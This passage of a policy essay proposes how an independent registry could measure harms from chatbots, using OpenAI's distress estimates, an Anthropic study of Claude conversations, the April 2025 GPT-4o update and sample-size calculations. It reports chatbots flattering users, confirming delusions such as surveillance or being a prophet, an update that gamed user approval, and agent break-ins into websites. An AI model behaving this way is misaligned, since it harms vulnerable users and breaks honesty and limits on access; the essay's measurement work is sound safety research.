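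None of the companies can connect these records alone, but an independent body could. It could take the hospital's report of kidney failure, ask the pharmacy and the developer for the one relevant conversation, with the man's consent, and match the two without collecting everyone's logs. If the police received a suspicious tip, the body could ask developers whether any of their agents had submitted a form to that website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The police would first need a reason to be suspicious, and developers could give them one by having their agents label every form they submit as the work of an AI model.

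Merging reports from separate sources also lets the body estimate how many cases no one reported. Suppose deployers report 60 injuries of one kind and hospitals report 40, and 12 cases appear on both lists. Deployers caught 12 of the hospitals' 40 cases, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all cases, their 60 reports imply a total of 200. The two lists contain only 88 different cases, so about 112 went unreported. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the lists are independent and that the body matches cases correctly. If the worst injuries tend to appear on both lists, the true total is higher than 200.

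Such a body would need the legal power to make developers and deployers answer its questions. If a company could ignore a question about one conversation until the logs expired, the hospital's report would show only that a man took too much ibuprofen and had kidney failure, and no one could check whether the AI model had played a part. The body would not necessarily need power over AI models, because the California report suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that incident reports uncover. A health agency, for example, could take up the ibuprofen case once it knew about it.

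## Whether AI use can be enrolled, counted and followed

An independent body that matched reports of the same injury would still need a denominator. SCAAR gets its denominator by counting procedures, but chatbot use is harder to count. One person may have two accounts, share a third with a spouse, and use three companies' models in a week without giving any of the companies a real name.

### Users, conversations and tasks

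Stent researchers count patient-years. For AI, the best unit depends on the harm.

| Unit | Suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User-month (one person using a model for a month) | Harm that builds up in one person, such as dependence on a chatbot | Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who chats all night |
| Conversation | Faults in particular replies, such as bad medical advice | The count falls if people merge many short chats into one long one |
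| Agent task | Damage by AI agents that act on other systems | A spelling check counts the same as a day's work with access to a bank account |

The choice of unit can reverse a result. If a new version halves the number of harmful replies per conversation, but users like it enough to hold three times as many conversations each, the number of harmful replies per user rises by half.

To measure how often agents cause a harm, we need to know which tasks could have caused it. Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude found one for every 120 million transcripts. But a model cannot break into a real website without internet access, and among the transcripts that showed signs of such access, the rate was one in 2.3 million. The second figure is much more useful to a company deciding whether to connect an agent to the internet.

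Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs or affects many people is one incident or many. A registry can largely avoid this problem by counting the people harmed and the time they spent using the model, and by recording the shared fault separately.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table's last column is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, slightly below the total in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

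| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide includes vaguer signs than the user figure does. More importantly, the user figures count people who showed signs of distress, and nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and it may have helped some of them.

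The estimates also depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis, and the detector catches 40 of them but also flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It will report about 90 cases, nearly twice the true number. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the reported number drops to about 65 even though the users haven't changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its current estimates.

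A yearly share can't be calculated from a weekly one either. If the same 0.15% of users discuss suicide every week, the share over a year is still 0.15%. If different users do so each week, it is almost 8%. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires following individual users.

More recent publications have not updated these estimates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new safeguards but gives no new figures on how many users are in distress. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. These figures are useful as a denominator, but they don't measure harm, and a low average can hide a small group of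 very heavy users.

Mengesha and colleagues, working as outsiders, used such figures to estimate how many bad responses chatbots gave in conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that weekly users of all chatbots in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed that 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share of bad responses, which fell from 60% at the start to 8% by the end. The estimated number of bad responses still rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million, because the number of conversations tripled.

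The direction of this result is plausible, but the totals are probably much too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because its models handled them badly, and it says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The calculation also applies one company's estimate for a single week to every chatbot over two years. Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that harm per conversation fell or held steady while use grew.

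### How companies study chats without reading them

Human reviewers cannot read enough conversations to produce such estimates. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Companies therefore use AI models to read the conversations, and researchers see only totals and summaries.

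Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this method to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent.
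2. A larger model rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several kinds of risk.
3. The larger model wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone's exact words.

In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. It told some users that they were right about being under surveillance, or that they were prophets. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

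The ratings are only moderately precise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has four levels, so a case that the human rated severe and the model rated moderate would count as agreement. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

A bigger limitation is that privacy rules confined Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. They could see Claude confirm a user's belief that their family was plotting against them, but not whether that user came back the next day, lost interest or ended up in hospital. They point out that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

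### Linking a chat to a hospital record

*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of health records at a large medical centre. Chatbots were associated with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of these cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This may help show who is most vulnerable. But the records include only cases in which someone noted the chatbot use, and they cannot show how many people used chatbots without becoming ill.

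Individual psychiatric cases, like the first four patients with late clots, can only raise a suspicion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use AI, notes that such reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and that some patients admit to using a chatbot but do not reveal what they told it. One case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, calls for long-term studies of whole populations and suggests that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, how often and what for. The answers would be much easier to combine if hospitals recorded them in a standard form.

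Linking AI usage records to health records requires a way to identify the same person in both, and chat accounts have no equivalent of Sweden's identity numbers. An independent body could recruit volunteers and give each one a random code. The developer would report each volunteer's dates and hours of use and model versions under that code, but not the text of their conversations. A health authority would report hospital admissions and deaths under the same code. Analysts could then see, for example, that volunteer 40172 used a certain version for three months and went into hospital in the fourth, without learning the person's name.

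Under this arrangement, the developer would know which accounts belong to volunteers and could treat them with special care. Volunteers could instead download their own chat histories and hand them over, which would also cover people who use several companies' models. But this works only if the downloaded file identifies the model version.

SCAAR enrols patients unless they opt out. The same rule would be hard to defend for conversations about marriages, debts and thoughts of suicide. Volunteers should agree separately to share their usage, to share any text, and to let the body search their health records, and they should know how long each permission lasts. They should also decide in advance what happens to these permissions if they die or become too ill to consent, because those outcomes are the most important to record.

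Asking for consent will skew the panel, because a man who believes that an intelligence agency is watching him is unlikely to join. Comparing the panel with random samples of anonymised conversations can show how large the skew is. If 0.08% of all conversations contain a delusion that the model confirmed, but only 0.02% of the volunteers' conversations do, the panel is missing many of the people most at risk.

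OpenAI already connects warning signs across some users' conversations. Its May 2026 update introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that help ChatGPT respond to the same person in a later chat. But OpenAI writes them only in rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time, so they would be of little use for studying what happens to people over a year.

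### Versions that last a few months

A stent stays in place for years, but ChatGPT's users may get a different model without noticing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default model in May 2026, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 August, according to the company's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

Model names do not reliably identify versions either. After that update, ChatGPT used the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex, the company's coding product, still used the July versions under the same names. A registry that recorded only "GPT-5" would have mixed the version of 15 August 2025, which scored 27% on a set of difficult mental health conversations, with the version of 3 October, which scored 93%.

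For harms that appear quickly, analysts can divide each person's time between versions. A user who spends three months on one version and two on the next contributes three user-months to the first and two to the second. If she is harmed within days of a bad reply, analysts count the harm against the version that produced the reply.

This method does not suit delayed harms, because almost nobody will have used a single version for a year. Researchers could instead study features that survive several updates, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations or a companion's romantic personality. A developer could also keep a random group of users on an older version, but only while there was no good reason to think it less safe. Even then, the result might describe a model that few people still use, much as the DAPT trial's best evidence was for stents that doctors were abandoning.

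### Who is the comparison group?

Comparing users with non-users would repeat SCAAR's difficulty with confounding, probably in a worse form. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to one all night because of the illness, and the record will then show heavy use followed by a hospital admission. A propensity score cannot correct for this if the illness was still undiagnosed when the heavy use began.

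People also choose between models. If a companion app attracts unhappy teenagers and a coding assistant attracts software engineers, the companion app will have more suicides among its users even if it prevents some.

Developers have an advantage over the Swedish researchers because they can decide at random who gets which version. OpenAI already does something like this before a release. In what it calls a small-scale A/B test, it gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. If it assigns users at random, the two groups should start with the same mix of lonely, ill and healthy people. Each person must keep the same version throughout, because a user who switches versions between chats belongs to neither group.

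Randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a chatbot shows whether the new version is worse, but not whether chatbots harm people. If both versions encourage delusions equally often, the experiment will find no difference. Researchers could approximate an unexposed group by giving free subscriptions to a random half of volunteers who do not yet use chatbots. However, some of the other half would start using chatbots anyway, and people who have avoided them so far may react differently from existing users.

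### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and finished about a day later.

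OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes these changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The model also did well in the A/B test, because the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

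The A/B test failed because it measured approval, which the faulty training had increased. A bigger test would have given the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion. A safety experiment therefore needs an outcome that a model cannot improve by flattering its users, such as a blind grader's judgement of whether the model endorsed a delusion.

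The release also shows how quickly exposure builds up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. If all of them had the update for four days, they accumulated about 65 million user-months. The true figure must be lower, since not everyone opens ChatGPT every day, but it would still be enough to study some rare injuries. However, OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people were harmed. Nearly everyone also got the update at once, so no group remained on the old version for comparison.

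If OpenAI had limited the update to a random 1% of users for two weeks, 5 million people would have tried it, for a total of about 2.3 million user-months. The other 99% would have been the comparison group. Complaints about the flattery might have taken a little longer to appear, but far fewer people would have been exposed to it.

### A registry with numbers

Suppose an injury occurs once per 100,000 user-months with the current version, and a regulator wants to know whether a new version doubles that rate. With the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of user-months that each version needs is:

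(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00002 + 0.00001) ÷ (0.00002 − 0.00001)² ≈ 2.35 million

The expected counts are about 47 injuries with the new version and 24 with the old one. If the study records only a tenth of injuries, it needs ten times as much use of each version, or 23.5 million user-months per version. This assumes that the study misses the same share of injuries with both versions, which may not hold if one gets more publicity.

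The suicide rate in the United States is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, which is close to one per 100,000 user-months. A study of this size could detect a version that doubled the risk of suicide. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 165 million user-months per version and death records for all those users.

A panel of volunteers would need almost 1.6 million people to collect 2.35 million user-months for each of two versions in three months, and no panel could be that large. The registry therefore needs several parts, each for harms of a different frequency.

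| Part | Who is included | What it can measure | Amount needed per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of logs | A sample of all users, without names | How often the model confirms a delusion (0.076% of conversations) | 31,000 conversations |
| Consenting panel | Volunteers, with their health records and regular questionnaires | Harms that affect one person in 1,000 each month | 23,500 user-months, or about 7,800 people for three months |
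| Staged release linked to health records | A random share of all users | Harms that affect one person in 100,000 each month | 2.35 million user-months |

An independent body should draw and hold the log samples, because a developer that chose its own could leave out the worst conversations. The body would also need a count of each version's total use, which the developer can supply. Drawing the sample is technically easy. Shibu reports in *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* that OpenAI has already studied more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users to learn what people do with ChatGPT.

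Human reviewers should check some of the conversations that the AI grader flagged and some that it passed, to estimate false alarms and missed cases. When the body improves its grader, it should also run the new one on old conversations, to tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the grader. The body could keep conversations for this purpose from volunteers who agree to it, and delete everyone else's after grading.

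The panel would link the model's behavior to what happens to users. If volunteers whose delusions the model confirmed are hospitalized more often over the following year, a rise in such confirmations in the log samples is an early warning. The link would still be partly confounded, since people with stronger delusions may get more confirmation. Randomly assigning volunteers to a more or less flattering version would give better evidence, but an ethics board could reasonably refuse to allow a test of a version known to be worse.

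The staged release is the most powerful part but also the least practical, because it requires developers to hand over identifying details for millions of people who have not agreed to a study. Most countries would need a new law for that, and many people would reasonably object. A legislature might accept it if the study covered only deaths.

Outsiders can check how much a company's own detection misses by planting known cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit group Common Sense Media, did something similar with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that the link can take hours to activate and that most of the tests probably ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026),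 a Chinese news report. The testers said that some accounts had been linked long enough. Even if 13 fair tests produced no alert, the system could still be catching one case in five, so an official check would need hundreds of planted cases.

Small developers could not usefully take part, because a service with 10,000 users would need almost 20 years to reach 2.35 million user-months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that rules can base their thresholds on the number of users as well as on computation. The number of users makes more sense for a registry.

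### Misuse, open weights and catastrophes

Criminals will not join a panel, and their victims have usually never used the model. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could classify neither, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a rough count of potential targets, which is a weak substitute for the number of people criminals tried to deceive.

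Developers can count the requests for help with crime that they detect, but a rise may only mean that detection has improved. Surveys of fraud victims would be better for measuring common crimes. An average is the wrong measure for rare and serious crimes, because a model would be too dangerous to offer even if only one user in a billion got help that led to a working biological weapon.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with the developer. Download counts are a poor measure of this use, since a single download may serve a million of a company's customers or never be used at all. A registry could cover part of it by recruiting volunteers from the general population instead of through their accounts, and by asking companies that host open models for usage counts, but it would reach few people who chose an open model to avoid being watched.

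A registry is least useful against a one-off catastrophe. If the chance of an AI system causing one were 1% a year, five years of complete and accurate records would show no catastrophe 95% of the time, so a clean record would offer almost no reassurance. Some catastrophes could also begin inside a company, with a model that has no outside users to enrol.

Near misses are more common than disasters, and counting them can show whether a company's controls are getting worse. But the four break-ins that Anthropic found do not give a probability of disaster, because nobody knows how many such break-ins precede a disaster. Each is worth investigating, and a detailed incident report is more useful for that than a rate.
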